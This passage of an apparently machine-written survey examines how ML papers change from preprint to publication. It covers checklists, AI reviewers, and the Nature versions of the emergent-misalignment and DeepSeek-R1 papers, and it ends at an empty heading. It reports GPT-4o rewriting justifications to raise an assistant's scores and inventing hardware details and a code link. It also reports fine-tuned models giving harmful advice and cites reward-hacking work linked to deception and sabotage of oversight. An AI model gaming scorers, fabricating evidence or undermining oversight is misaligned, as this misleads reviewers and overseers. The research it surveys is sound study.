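Goldberg and colleagues compared the first two checklists for each of the 40 papers that authors submitted more than once. Authors changed at least one answer in 22 pairs and at least one justification in 39. In 35 of those 39, they rewrote more than six justifications, and over half of the rewritten ones at least doubled in length. The most common change of answer, in five papers, was from "NA" to "Yes" on whether new datasets or code came with documentation. Three authors changed "No" to "Yes" on error bars.

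A longer justification could refer to a new paragraph in the paper or just describe an unchanged paper at greater length. Goldberg and colleagues analysed only the checklists, so they can't say how often each happened.

They also had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications up to three times to get higher scores from the assistant, without changing the paper. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o invented a description of the hardware for one paper and supplied a placeholder link to code, and the assistant accepted both.

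### Whether language models penalise candour

Authors' fear of stating limitations may depend on who reviews the paper. In 2026, the AAAI conference gave every main-track submission an AI-generated review alongside the human ones. At ICML that year, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who weren't allowed to use language models said they had used them anyway. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports both facts and tests whether language models mark authors down for admitting weaknesses.

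Guo used 21 public papers that had won awards or received a decision at ICLR 2026. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, marked the passages in which authors stated weaknesses or negative results of their own. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked them, and Guo read a sample. Guo then made two versions of each paper. One had the limitations removed, typically about 1,300 characters. The other had a similar amount of background text removed and served as a control, since cutting any passage might affect a score.

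The same two OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed both versions and estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions. Compared with deleting background, deleting the limitations lowered the estimate by an average of 1.1 points for the OpenAI models and 1.4 for Opus, but both margins of error included zero. At the upper ends of those margins, stating limitations would lower a paper's estimate by an average of 0.1 points with the OpenAI models and 0.8 with Opus.

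Two papers rose by 3 or more percentile points when their limitations were removed, and four fell by 3 or more. These changes are small, since two reviews of the same unedited paper by the OpenAI models typically differed by 2 points. Opus would have accepted the same four papers with or without their limitations.

The experiment found no sign that candour hurt these papers on average, but the result may not hold for weaker papers, because a limitation that does little harm to an award-winning paper might be more damaging to one near the borderline. Guo's review form also had nothing about limitations on it. Some AI reviewers are given the NeurIPS instructions to reward authors for being open about weaknesses, as in a prompt reproduced in *CoCoReviewBench* (2026). Those instructions could make them more lenient.

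How often AI reviewers credit a paper for reporting its limitations honestly may depend on the model. Claude models from Opus 5 onwards listed this as a strength in 50% to 67% of their reviews, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6, released about six months earlier.

A paper can also be about limitations, for example if its main finding is that language models are biased or easy to trick into giving harmful answers. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) paired each such paper with one that proposed a new method and had the same score from human reviewers at ICLR. AI reviewers scored the papers about limitations lower, by 0.475 points on a scale of 1 to 10 with GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by 0.313 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

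This difference could decide whether a paper near the cut-off is accepted. The simulated conference in the study accepted papers with an average score of 6 or more, so a method paper scoring 6.2 would be accepted, while its partner could score 5.8 and be rejected.

Li and colleagues first noticed the pattern in a simulation that began with 100 real ICLR submissions. Language models reviewed the papers, revised the low-scoring ones in response and reviewed them again, for up to six rounds. Most of the papers that still scored poorly at the end were about failures or risks, although human reviewers had given them average scores of 4.5 to 6.5 and ICLR had accepted several. After five revisions, these papers' average scores had fallen with two of the three models and barely changed with the third.

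The researchers found this pattern after seeing the scores, so a test on new papers would be more convincing. The two experiments also don't conflict, because Guo removed admissions about the authors' own work, while Li and colleagues compared papers about the weaknesses of AI systems.

### Added, moved and resolved limitations

Comparing the number of limitations in two versions of a paper can be misleading, because the number can change for several reasons. TallyBench added one limitation after review and resolved another with new questions. The table also includes a warning that models might have seen some of the accounts during training, which the paper could have included in its first version and later moved or deleted.

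| What the authors do | Example | Limitations in the main text | Limitations in the whole paper | Does the weakness remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a limitation after review | All five accountants work for one firm | One more | One more | Yes |
| Move one to an appendix | Models may have seen some of the accounts in training | One fewer | No change | Yes |
| Resolve one with new work | The questions are only in English, until the authors add German and Japanese | One fewer | One fewer | Mostly not |
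| Delete one | Models may have seen some of the accounts in training | One fewer | One fewer | Yes |

A count doesn't distinguish the last two rows, so a coder has to check whether the published version contains new work that addresses the weakness. Even then, the solution may be partial, since results in three languages are weak evidence about a fourth.

A limitation in an appendix is still public, but fewer people will read it. Guo's AI reviewers received only the text before the references, so moving a limitation to an appendix would have had the same effect for them as deleting it.

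New experiments can also reveal weaknesses. If TallyBench's best model scored much lower in Japanese, the authors would have a new limitation to report in place of the one they resolved. Reviewers sometimes ask for such evidence, and the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model gained safety evaluations during review.

Reviewers may drop a complaint that hasn't been resolved. Li and colleagues looked at 230 complaints that AI reviewers made about the first versions of 22 papers but not about the revised versions. Rewriting the text couldn't resolve 56 of these, which needed new figures, models or baselines. Human annotators found that the revisions had resolved 81 of the other 174, so about two-thirds of the 230 complaints disappeared without being resolved. Human reviewers may be more consistent, but they also write new reviews when a paper goes to another conference.

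Authors may promise in a rebuttal to add something to the limitations, and *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) says they can do so in the camera-ready version. But *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports an audit of ICLR 2025 which found that authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper and left about a quarter of them unfulfilled in the camera-ready version. Missing experiments were among the most common unfulfilled commitments. If authors also deleted the limitation that a missing experiment was meant to resolve, readers would see neither the experiment nor the limitation.

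### The gap in the machine learning evidence

Nobody seems to have tracked stated limitations from preprint to published version across many machine learning papers. Thaeprasit and colleagues studied only accepted papers, and Goldberg and colleagues compared checklists from before submission. Lu didn't report limitations sections separately.

The ACL Rolling Review records would suit such a study. The service has required a limitations section since December 2023, so coders would usually have one to compare in each version. Konan and colleagues found that initial ICLR submissions were public for 2020 to 2023 but not for 2024. Coders could list every limitation in a draft and record whether the final paper kept, moved, resolved or dropped it. They would then look for limitations that appear only in the final paper and check the reviews to see who raised them.

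The result for machine learning papers could be quite different from the 56% increase in trial reports. Researchers can sometimes run a missing experiment during review, so papers could lose limitations about as often as they gain them. The average number of limitations would then stay about the same even if review changed most of them.

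## Two AI papers followed from preprint to Nature

*Nature*'s published referee reports let readers follow a paper closely through review. Such reports exist for two well-known AI papers that started as preprints, one on emergent misalignment and the other on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### The emergent misalignment paper

In February 2025, researchers released a preprint about an unexpected effect of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular set of examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. When a user complained about their husband, for instance,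 the model suggested in one answer that they consider hiring a hitman.

The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned answer is one that conflicts with human values. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

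They also fine-tuned models on secure code, on examples of complying with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. None of these models became broadly misaligned in the same way. The researchers hypothesize that the apparent intent behind the training examples matters, as well as the content.

*Nature* received the manuscript on 18 April 2025, accepted it on 19 November and published it on 14 January 2026, 11 months after the preprint. Before then, the researchers also published the work at ICML as *Emergent misalignment: narrow finetuning can produce broadly misaligned LLMs*. The *Nature* title leaves out the name of the effect, so a study that matched versions by title would not pair the article with its preprint.

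The journal's *Peer Review File* contains two rounds of reports and two author replies. Referee 1 found the result surprising and important and mainly wanted a clearer explanation. Referee 2 found it original but of "questionable significance" and asked for a lot more. Referee 3 only helped write one of the other two reports.

### Evidence from other domains

Referee 2 mainly wanted to know whether the effect occurs outside coding, since it might be a quirk of code or even of one dataset. The authors replied that they had already produced it with a second dataset, of sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. For other domains, they cited papers that had come out since their preprint. Turner and colleagues, for example, had fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, and up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned.

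Referee 2 objected that these results were still not in the paper itself. The authors replied that the editor had told them they could cite the experiments without repeating them.

The published article cites four papers on this point, all as preprints, and two of them share authors with the *Nature* article. So although *Nature*'s referees examined the original experiments, much of the evidence that the effect is general came from work that had not been peer reviewed.

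Referee 2 also doubted that anyone would fine-tune a real product on such data. The authors cited a study by Wang and colleagues of reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes in how its work is scored, and described the result as "a form of emergent misalignment". But earlier in the same reply they had written that the training in that study increased deception and sabotage of oversight without causing broad misalignment. Neither referee mentioned the discrepancy in the second round.

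In their second reply, the authors agreed that when practitioners choose their data carefully, "the likelihood of encountering EM [emergent misalignment] is low". They don't say this in the published article, where they warn instead that narrow fine-tuning is common in industry and could lead to broad misalignment in practice. Both statements can be true, but someone judging how urgent the problem is would want to read both.

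### A mechanism and defences

Referee 2 wanted an explanation of why narrow training has such broad effects, and suggested studying the models' internal activations and initial training data. The authors replied that the paper was already long and that they couldn't include extensive analysis within *Nature*'s limits. They left the question about initial training data for future work.

For the activations, they again cited other papers. Wang and colleagues had found internal features, including one they named "toxic persona", that become stronger when a model trains on tasks such as writing insecure code. The article's discussion presents this as support for the idea that the same features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, but describes the cause as an open question.

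In the second round, Referee 2 argued that the effect was unsurprising. Earlier research had found a single direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so narrow training might switch off refusal everywhere. The authors replied that complying with a harmful request is different from giving a harmful answer to a harmless question. Their controls support this distinction. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned, while models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests. The authors rewrote the introduction to make the distinction clearer.

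Referee 2 also asked them to test defences or explain why none were possible. They did neither, saying this was outside the paper's scope, but added a paragraph about other people's work. One defence is to mix harmless examples into the training data. According to the authors' first reply, Wang and colleagues found that when the bad examples were insecure code, misalignment appeared only if they made up at least 75% of the data. When the bad examples were medical advice, it appeared at 25%. The *Nature* article gives only the 75% figure, which is the more reassuring one.

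### Judging the answers

The researchers had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values. They excluded answers that made too little sense and counted scores below 30 as misaligned. Referee 2 wanted them to compare GPT-4o with other judges or with people.

The authors replied that they had already tested the judge on a model instructed to be either evil or helpful, and that the judge could distinguish the two. They had also read answers themselves and broadly agreed with the scores, apart from some failures described in an appendix. They did not add a formal comparison with human raters. They acknowledge in the article that a model may not capture everything a person would notice.

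According to the supplementary information for *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the judge was told that the researcher is worried the model might be harmful and doesn't want to miss any harmful cases. This could push the judge towards finding harm. But the original GPT-4o scored 0% under the same judge, so there were probably few false positives.

Referee 2 had another concern about measurement. Besides the eight selected questions, the authors had written and preregistered 48 more to check that the effect wasn't limited to those eight. Every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the 48 about 3% of the time or less. The authors responded with results from GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model that gave misaligned answers much more often. They argued that "the exact quantification of the effect is not that important" because their aim was to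 show that it exists.

Yet the published abstract reports misaligned answers in "as many as 50% of cases", which is roughly the rate for GPT-4.1. The headline figure rose because the researchers added that model, and the rate for GPT-4o is still 20%. The main text doesn't mention the 48 registered questions.

### The argument over the name

Referee 2 also complained about language that treated models like people. The authors had suggested that a model might perceive deception in its training examples. Referee 2 thought a simpler explanation was possible, because asking for insecure code for use in a class gives the model a strong harmless context. The authors defended the idea with more follow-up papers. The published article still refers to the "perceived intent of the assistant", but presents it as a hypothesis. It also describes the harmful behaviour as not goal-directed, which is more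 cautious than claiming that the models have bad intentions.

The longest argument was over the word "emergent", which researchers who study complex systems use in a different sense. Referee 2 thought it sounded like "hype" and proposed "narrow-to-wide misalignment". The authors first replied that changing the name would be impractical because several later papers already used it. Referee 2 answered that unreviewed papers were no reason to keep a misleading term and that *Nature* should not become "complicit in this confusion".

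In their second reply, the authors relied on a common definition from language model research, in which an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They kept the name, added an explanation to the introduction and wrote a longer note for the supplementary information. In the note, they report more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and almost none in the smaller GPT-4o mini. They concede that it is hard to show that weak models can't become misaligned at all.

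The follow-up papers weaken this defence. To show that the effect occurs in many models, the authors cited Turner and colleagues, who found it in every model they tested, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The effect generally grew with model size, but an effect that already appears weakly in small models doesn't quite fit the definition.

The dispute also shows one way a preprint can limit what review can change. By the time the referees objected, other researchers had been using the name for months. The authors did drop it from the title, but they didn't explain why in either reply.

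### What the authors did with the smaller requests

Referee 2 made most of the smaller requests too.

| Request | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Test at lower temperatures, which make a model's answers less random | The effect appeared at every temperature, with no clear pattern | Added |
| Give the number-sequence experiment controls or move it to an appendix | Two controls showed little or no misalignment, and the experiment stayed in the main text | Added |
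| Define the error bars in each figure caption | The authors moved the definition from a footnote | Added |
| Try different proportions of insecure examples | The authors described Wang and colleagues' results | Answered with a citation |
| Test more base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions | The authors considered one enough and cited similar results from others | Declined |
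| Train a model on harmless code with alarming words such as "exploit" | The insecure code didn't contain "exploit" or "kill", and a control model had already trained on the same code | Declined |
| Discuss research on making models forget things | The authors drafted a paragraph but left it out | Declined |

Some of these refusals were reasonable. If the words in the code had caused the effect, it should also have appeared in the control model whose users had asked for insecure code.

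The researchers' refusal to test more base models is more questionable. A base model fine-tuned on the code answered every question with code, so they had to ask their questions inside a programming task. That makes it hard to separate broad misalignment from the insecure code the model had learned to write. The article advises caution about the exact rates, but it also states that the results rule out the idea that the effect depends on how developers train models after the base stage.

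The article describes the number-sequence, base-model and training-over-time experiments as new compared with the researchers' earlier work. The referees discussed all three in their first reports, so the experiments were in the manuscript before review. A reader without the referee file could easily assume that the referees had asked for them.

Referee 1 recommended acceptance after the first revision. Referee 2 still had "substantial reservations" and listed four things that would address them: a clearer comparison with related problems, a change of terminology, a rigorous analysis of the cause, and defences. The authors then rewrote every section, but they kept the name and did not test any defences. *Nature* accepted the paper. The file doesn't include another report from Referee 2, who may not have been satisfied.

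### DeepSeek-R1's three texts

The first arXiv version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is dated 22 January 2025. It covers two main models, R1-Zero and R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers to problems such as maths questions. For R1, it added training on thousands of worked examples and other data, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

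*Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper on 17 September 2025 under a slightly different title, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek did not update the arXiv copy until 4 January 2026, so it still showed the January 2025 text for more than three months after the *Nature* paper appeared. The abstract in the second arXiv version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is almost word for word the same as the one in *Nature*. That version is a postprint under the preprint's title, so anyone who compares it with the journal article will find that hardly anything changed.

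### The scores

R1's scores on all six benchmarks in DeepSeek's opening chart from January are the same in the first arXiv version and in *Nature*. The scores include 79.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 71.0% to 77.9%, and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 73.3% to 75.8%. Three other scores didn't change. This suggests that DeepSeek retested the same model, although it might have used a different checkpoint (a copy saved during training). The main text of the *Nature* article gives the new numbers without mentioning the old ones.

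R1-Zero's new AIME score makes training without worked examples look better. R1-Zero was 8.8 points behind R1 in the January preprint but only 1.9 points behind in *Nature*. The new score is also higher than the 74.4% that DeepSeek reported in January for an early version of OpenAI's o1. A study comparing the two versions would record a rise of about seven points if it took R1-Zero as the main result, but no change if it took R1.

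### The wording

The abstract of the January preprint named both models and claimed that R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1. The *Nature* abstract names neither model and doesn't mention OpenAI. Its main claim is that reinforcement learning can teach a language model to reason without human-written examples of reasoning. Comparisons with rival models are now in the supplementary information. The focus has moved from a product to a method, as one would expect when a company report becomes a journal article.

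DeepSeek also toned down its human-like descriptions of the model in response to the referees, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, which reprints a news report from *Nature*. Several passages show this:

| January preprint | *Nature* article |
|---|---|
| An "aha moment" for the model as well as for the researchers | An "aha moment" that consists of a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" |
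| Reinforcement learning could unlock "new levels of intelligence in artificial systems" | It could unlock "higher levels of capabilities in LLMs" |
| The model's development is "a fascinating demonstration" of what the method can do | The model's development underlines the "power and beauty" of the method |

The new description of the "aha moment" is more useful because other researchers can count how often a model writes "wait" but can't check whether it had an insight. The article still includes an example in which the model writes that it has had an aha moment, and the caption calls this an aha moment for the researchers too. The terms "thinking time" and "self-evolution" also remain.

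The published version's conclusion also predicts that machines trained this way are "poised to surpass human capabilities" on tasks where a program can check the answers.

### Safety tests and newer exams

The contents list of the January preprint has no section on safety. The *Nature* article has an ethics and safety statement, and its supplementary information contains a safety report covering standard benchmarks, DeepSeek's own tests, several languages, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Guo and colleagues rate R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as superior when DeepSeek's separate risk control system is running.

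The distinction matters because R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public. Anyone who downloads them gets a model of moderate safety and has to add any risk controls themselves. According to the article, further fine-tuning could weaken R1's protections. The safety report came out almost eight months after the model, by which time people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Scientific American.

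The published version also deals with contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, which means a high score may reflect memory. The supplementary information for *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* refers to steps taken against contamination and gives results on more recent mathematics competitions, including the 2025 AIME. That exam took place after DeepSeek released R1, so the released model can't have trained on its questions. The AIME result is better evidence than an assurance that DeepSeek had filtered the data, but it is little help in judging contamination in the coding and science tests.

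### Training costs

In the supplementary information, DeepSeek also disclosed for the first time that R1 had cost the equivalent of $294,000 to train. The base model had cost about $6 million, so R1's training cost was less than 5% of the combined total.

The subheading of the Scientific American reprint misleadingly states that DeepSeek made the model for $300,000, but the article explains that the base model cost far more. The lower figure still suggests that a team with a good base model could add reasoning fairly cheaply.

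### Whether DeepSeek used its rivals' outputs

In January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. This would have weakened the claim that reinforcement learning produced R1's abilities. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models.

The supplementary information makes a narrower claim, that DeepSeek trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text generated by other models. But some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

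In the same passage, DeepSeek's researchers also note that the base model had been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. They believe this allowed it to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. People had written many of the examples that made the method possible, even though DeepSeek didn't ask anyone to label them. Someone who read only the abstract might think the model had learned to reason from rewards alone.

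The referees and other experts were fairly satisfied. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told *Nature*'s reporter that he couldn't be completely sure that R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested DeepSeek's method could produce high performance without them. These attempts are stronger support than DeepSeek's own denial because they don't depend on trusting the company, but they show at most that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's examples. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, praised DeepSeek's openness but thought it was too early to draw conclusions about how its models work inside.

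### What DeepSeek still did not disclose

DeepSeek published samples of its data but not the full training data. An AI governance researcher who wrote a critical commentary on the paper in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* argues in a post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, that disclosure was still inadequate. The 83-page supplement gives the number of maths problems and the amount of code, but the researcher found nothing on exactly where the data came from, how DeepSeek collected it, or whether it contained biases or copyrighted material.

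The critic also complains, a little harshly, that the main text describes the data in only one sentence. The article does explain, for example, that the prompts for 66,000 pairs of answers came from open-source datasets or from users who had agreed to share them. But an outsider couldn't rebuild the training data from such descriptions or check it for test questions.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which records what the company disclosed, supports the complaint. In it, DeepSeek describes its data in general terms, such as publicly available information from the internet and datasets licensed from third parties.

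The same critic considers the safety tests thorough but static, because the testers prepared them in advance, while real attackers adapt. The critic also notes that the paper doesn't discuss who is responsible when the model produces harmful content. Reviewers could have asked for a test in which people try to break the model, but a discussion of legal responsibility may be too much to expect from a paper on training methods.

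*Nature* welcomed the paper in an editorial, *Bring us your LLMs: why peer review is good for AI models*. The summary in Nature Asia's *Volume 645 Number 8081* describes R1 as the first major language model to be published after review by a journal, and as a welcome step towards transparency. *Nature* has an interest in this conclusion because it wants companies to submit more such papers, but the added safety report, newer exams and cost figure give the editorial some support. The paper passed review with data still undisclosed, so companies can pass without full disclosure.

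### The two papers before and after

This section compares the *Nature* version of the emergent misalignment paper with the earlier work and the manuscript that the journal's referees read, and the *Nature* version of DeepSeek-R1 with its first arXiv version.

| Paper | Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Result | 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight questions were misaligned | Unchanged, plus about 50% for GPT-4.1 |
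| Emergent misalignment | Framing | Name of the effect in the title | Name only in the text, with an explanation; a clearer distinction from models that comply with harmful requests |
| Emergent misalignment | Limitations | Included errors by the GPT-4o judge | Tests may not predict practical harm; most follow-up data was partly synthetic; the cause is unresolved |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Result | AIME: R1 79.8%, R1-Zero 71.0% | AIME: R1 79.8%, R1-Zero 77.9% |
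| DeepSeek-R1 | Framing | R1 is comparable to OpenAI's o1 | Reinforcement learning can teach reasoning without human-written examples |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Limitations | Included language mixing and poor readability in R1-Zero; no safety section | Six limitations, including reward hacking; moderate safety without extra controls |

Both papers kept their main claims, and the headline numbers that changed all went up, because the researchers had tested a newer model or reported a higher score. An evidence table that includes either paper should therefore record which model and which version of the paper each number came from.

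### Why ordinary papers may differ

Two prominent *Nature* papers are a poor guide to what happens to most machine learning papers. The emergent misalignment paper spent seven months in review, with two rounds of revision. NeurIPS allows only a short rebuttal before the decision, not a revised paper, so authors have little chance to add anything like DeepSeek's safety report during review.

Both papers were also well known before their referees had finished. In their second reply, the emergent misalignment authors pointed out that their paper had collected 72 citations in a little over seven months. Because other researchers had followed up on the preprint, they could answer requests for new experiments by citing existing ones. Replications of DeepSeek's training method similarly helped to reassure Tunstall.

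*Nature* also accepted both papers. When authors refuse a referee's request and their paper is rejected, the referee reports usually stay private. The emergent misalignment authors kept their name for the effect and declined to test defences, but their success doesn't show that authors can generally do the same.

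## Preprints that are never published and errors that survive review

*Nature* accepted both of those papers, so each has a published version to compare with its preprint. Many preprints are never published, and researchers who compare versions have to leave them out. For example, Janda and colleagues found that 96% of clinical version pairs kept the same interpretation, but that figure excludes the 23% of their preprints that hadn't been published in a journal.

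### What the comparisons leave out

If 75 of every 100 preprints reach a journal and 96% of those keep their interpretation, then 72 keep it, 3 change it, and nobody knows whether the other 25 would have. Someone reading a new preprint can't rely on the 96%, because it applies only to preprints that a journal later publishes, and the reader doesn't yet know whether this one will be.

The figure for all 100 depends on how the missing 25 would have fared in review:

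| Assumption about the 25 unpublished preprints | Preprints out of 100 that keep their interpretation |
|---|---|
| All would have kept it | 97 |
| 96% would have kept it, like the published ones | 96 |
| 60% would have kept it | 87 |
| None would have kept it | 72 |

The second row is probably too generous, since reviewers reject some papers because they don't believe the conclusions. But the data are consistent with any figure from 72 to 97, and the range widens as the publication rate falls. If only half of 100 preprints reached a journal, 48 would have kept their interpretation, 2 would have changed it and 50 would be unknown.

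### How many computer science preprints reach a venue

The best estimate for computer science comes from Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*. They took 141,961 arXiv papers from 2008 to 2017 that had at least one computer science label, and looked for a published version of each in three steps:

1. The arXiv record already gave a DOI or a venue for 28.7% of the papers.
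2. Crossref and DBLP, two databases of publications, listed another 37.0% under the same title and with the same first author among the authors.
3. A language model matched a further 11.4% to publications with different titles.

In total, about 77% had reached a journal, conference or book, and 23% apparently had not.

The last step is the least certain. Lin and colleagues trained the model on pairs of titles. For the true pairs, they used arXiv papers whose titles had changed between versions. One paper had four titles, which made six pairs. For the false pairs, they paired a title with search results by entirely different authors. To count as a match, a publication also had to list the preprint's first author.

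The model classified 78% of the test pairs correctly, with an F1 of 0.72. Those figures would result if half the pairs were true and the model accepted no false pairs but missed about 44% of the true ones. If it missed retitled papers at that rate in the real collection, about 20% of the preprints were published under a new title and only 14% were unpublished. The model may also have mistaken an author's next paper on the same subject for the published version of the preprint. The test can't show how often this happened, because none of its false pairs shared an author.

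The sample also included postprints, which raise the published share. The publication rate fell over the decade, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the rapid growth in preprints. But they collected their data in 2019, when the newest papers had been public for only about two years, so part of the fall could be due to papers still being in review.

No newer estimate on this scale seems to exist. arXiv received about 13,000 submissions a month in 2019, less than a third of the October 2026 figure, so the share of preprints later published at a venue could be quite different now.

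### Why preprints stay unpublished

Lin and colleagues identify two reasons why some preprints are never published. Some are papers about arXiv itself, which the people who run it never meant to publish elsewhere. Others have arXiv records that mention a submission to a journal or conference but never led to a publication, presumably because the venue rejected the paper. Machine learning authors also leave preprints unpublished for other reasons, only some of which should make a reader doubt the results.

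Rejection is the hardest reason for non-publication to interpret. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of its 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). With so few places, reviewers reject papers that are wrong and papers that are just less exciting than others. If the reviews are public, readers can find out why a paper was rejected.

Authors sometimes abandon a paper because a student graduates and takes a job, or because they find a mistake. If they find a mistake but don't withdraw the preprint, its arXiv page stays the same, and only they know that the result is wrong.

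Academics need publications to get jobs and grants, but a company that releases a model mainly wants people to use it, so a report on its own website or on arXiv may be enough. For example, people had downloaded DeepSeek-R1 millions of times before *Nature* published the paper. The lack of a journal version therefore doesn't show that reviewers found problems, but it does mean that no journal has reviewed the work.

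New models can also make a preprint outdated before it is published. Suppose NeurIPS rejects TallyBench, and by the next deadline a new model answers 90% of the questions correctly. Reviewers would ask for results from the new model, and the authors might decide that a benchmark on which AI beats accountants isn't worth resubmitting. Their original result, that the six models they tested did worse than five accountants, could still be correct.

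Readers can rarely tell from an arXiv page which of these happened. Among the unpublished papers that Lin and colleagues found, 73% had only one version, so readers usually have no revisions to examine either. The unpublished papers were also cited less, with a median of one citation compared with ten for published papers. But ADADELTA, a 2012 preprint about a method for training neural networks, had more than 3,000 citations without ever being published.

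### Errors in accepted papers

The 72 preprints that kept their interpretation aren't necessarily right. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 published papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). They told it to report only objective errors, such as wrong formulas, faulty calculations and numbers in the text that contradict a table. A second GPT-5 pass removed false alarms.

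The software found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers. Just over half were in formulas or mathematical arguments. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Appendices don't fully explain the rise, since mistakes also became more common in the first ten pages.

Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263 (83%). They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the software found 60% of them. If both rates hold for the whole collection, the true average is higher than the reported one:

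4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.4 mistakes per paper

This is only a rough correction, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

Most of the mistakes were minor, but the software flagged some as potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a reader. About 27% of the papers had at least one of these. One ICLR paper described a dataset of 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the software classed 76 as potentially substantive and the human checkers classed 86, with 62 in common. Bianchi and colleagues didn't examine the submitted drafts, so their study doesn't show how many errors the reviewers had already caught.

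Reviewers also miss references to papers that don't exist, which language models sometimes invent. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) extracted about 742,000 references from papers at three language-processing conferences, used software to pick out suspicious ones, and checked those by hand. It found 20 papers with at least one nonexistent reference in 2024 and 275 in 2025. The real numbers are probably higher, because the researchers mostly checked references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences. The findings suggest that reviewers rarely look up references. An invented reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong, though, and some authors may have copied one from a faulty database.

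In July 2026, Hugging Face invited volunteers to use coding agents to try to reproduce papers accepted by ICML and publish their findings, which software then judged (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants tested claims from 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers (12%), verified at least one claim in 51%, and contradicted or disputed at least one in 23%.

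These percentages are hard to interpret because the organisers extracted about 16 claims per paper, so a paper could easily have one that held up and another that didn't. Many participants worked with $20 of computing credit, which isn't enough to repeat a large training run. Teams that tested the same paper reached conflicting results in 242 cases. In one case the organisers withdrew a finding that a paper was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

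Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, distinguish failed reproductions from problems that authors need to fix. For a smaller conference, STAI-X 2026, they had an AI agent check 133 tables and figures in 36 accepted papers before publication. Authors first filled in a checklist explaining what their code could reproduce. The agent's first attempt failed for 85 of the 133 results, but it judged that authors had nothing to fix in 68 of those cases, for instance because the data were private or the experiment would take too long. Human reviewers approved 20 complaints about ten papers, such as missing code or code that didn't match the paper. The authors answered all of them, though some results remained only partly reproduced.

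| Source | Accepted papers checked | Problem counted | Share of papers with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,500 from ICLR, NeurIPS and TMLR, 2018–2025 | A potentially substantive mistake, according to GPT-5 | 27% |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 5,290 from NeurIPS 2025 | An invented reference | At least 1% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 10,606 from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | A nonexistent reference | At least 2.6% |
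| Abid | 2,226 from ICML 2026 | A claim that a reproduction contradicted or disputed | 23% |
| Dong and colleagues | 36 from STAI-X 2026 | A problem that authors had to fix or explain | 28% |

### The proposal for a refutations track

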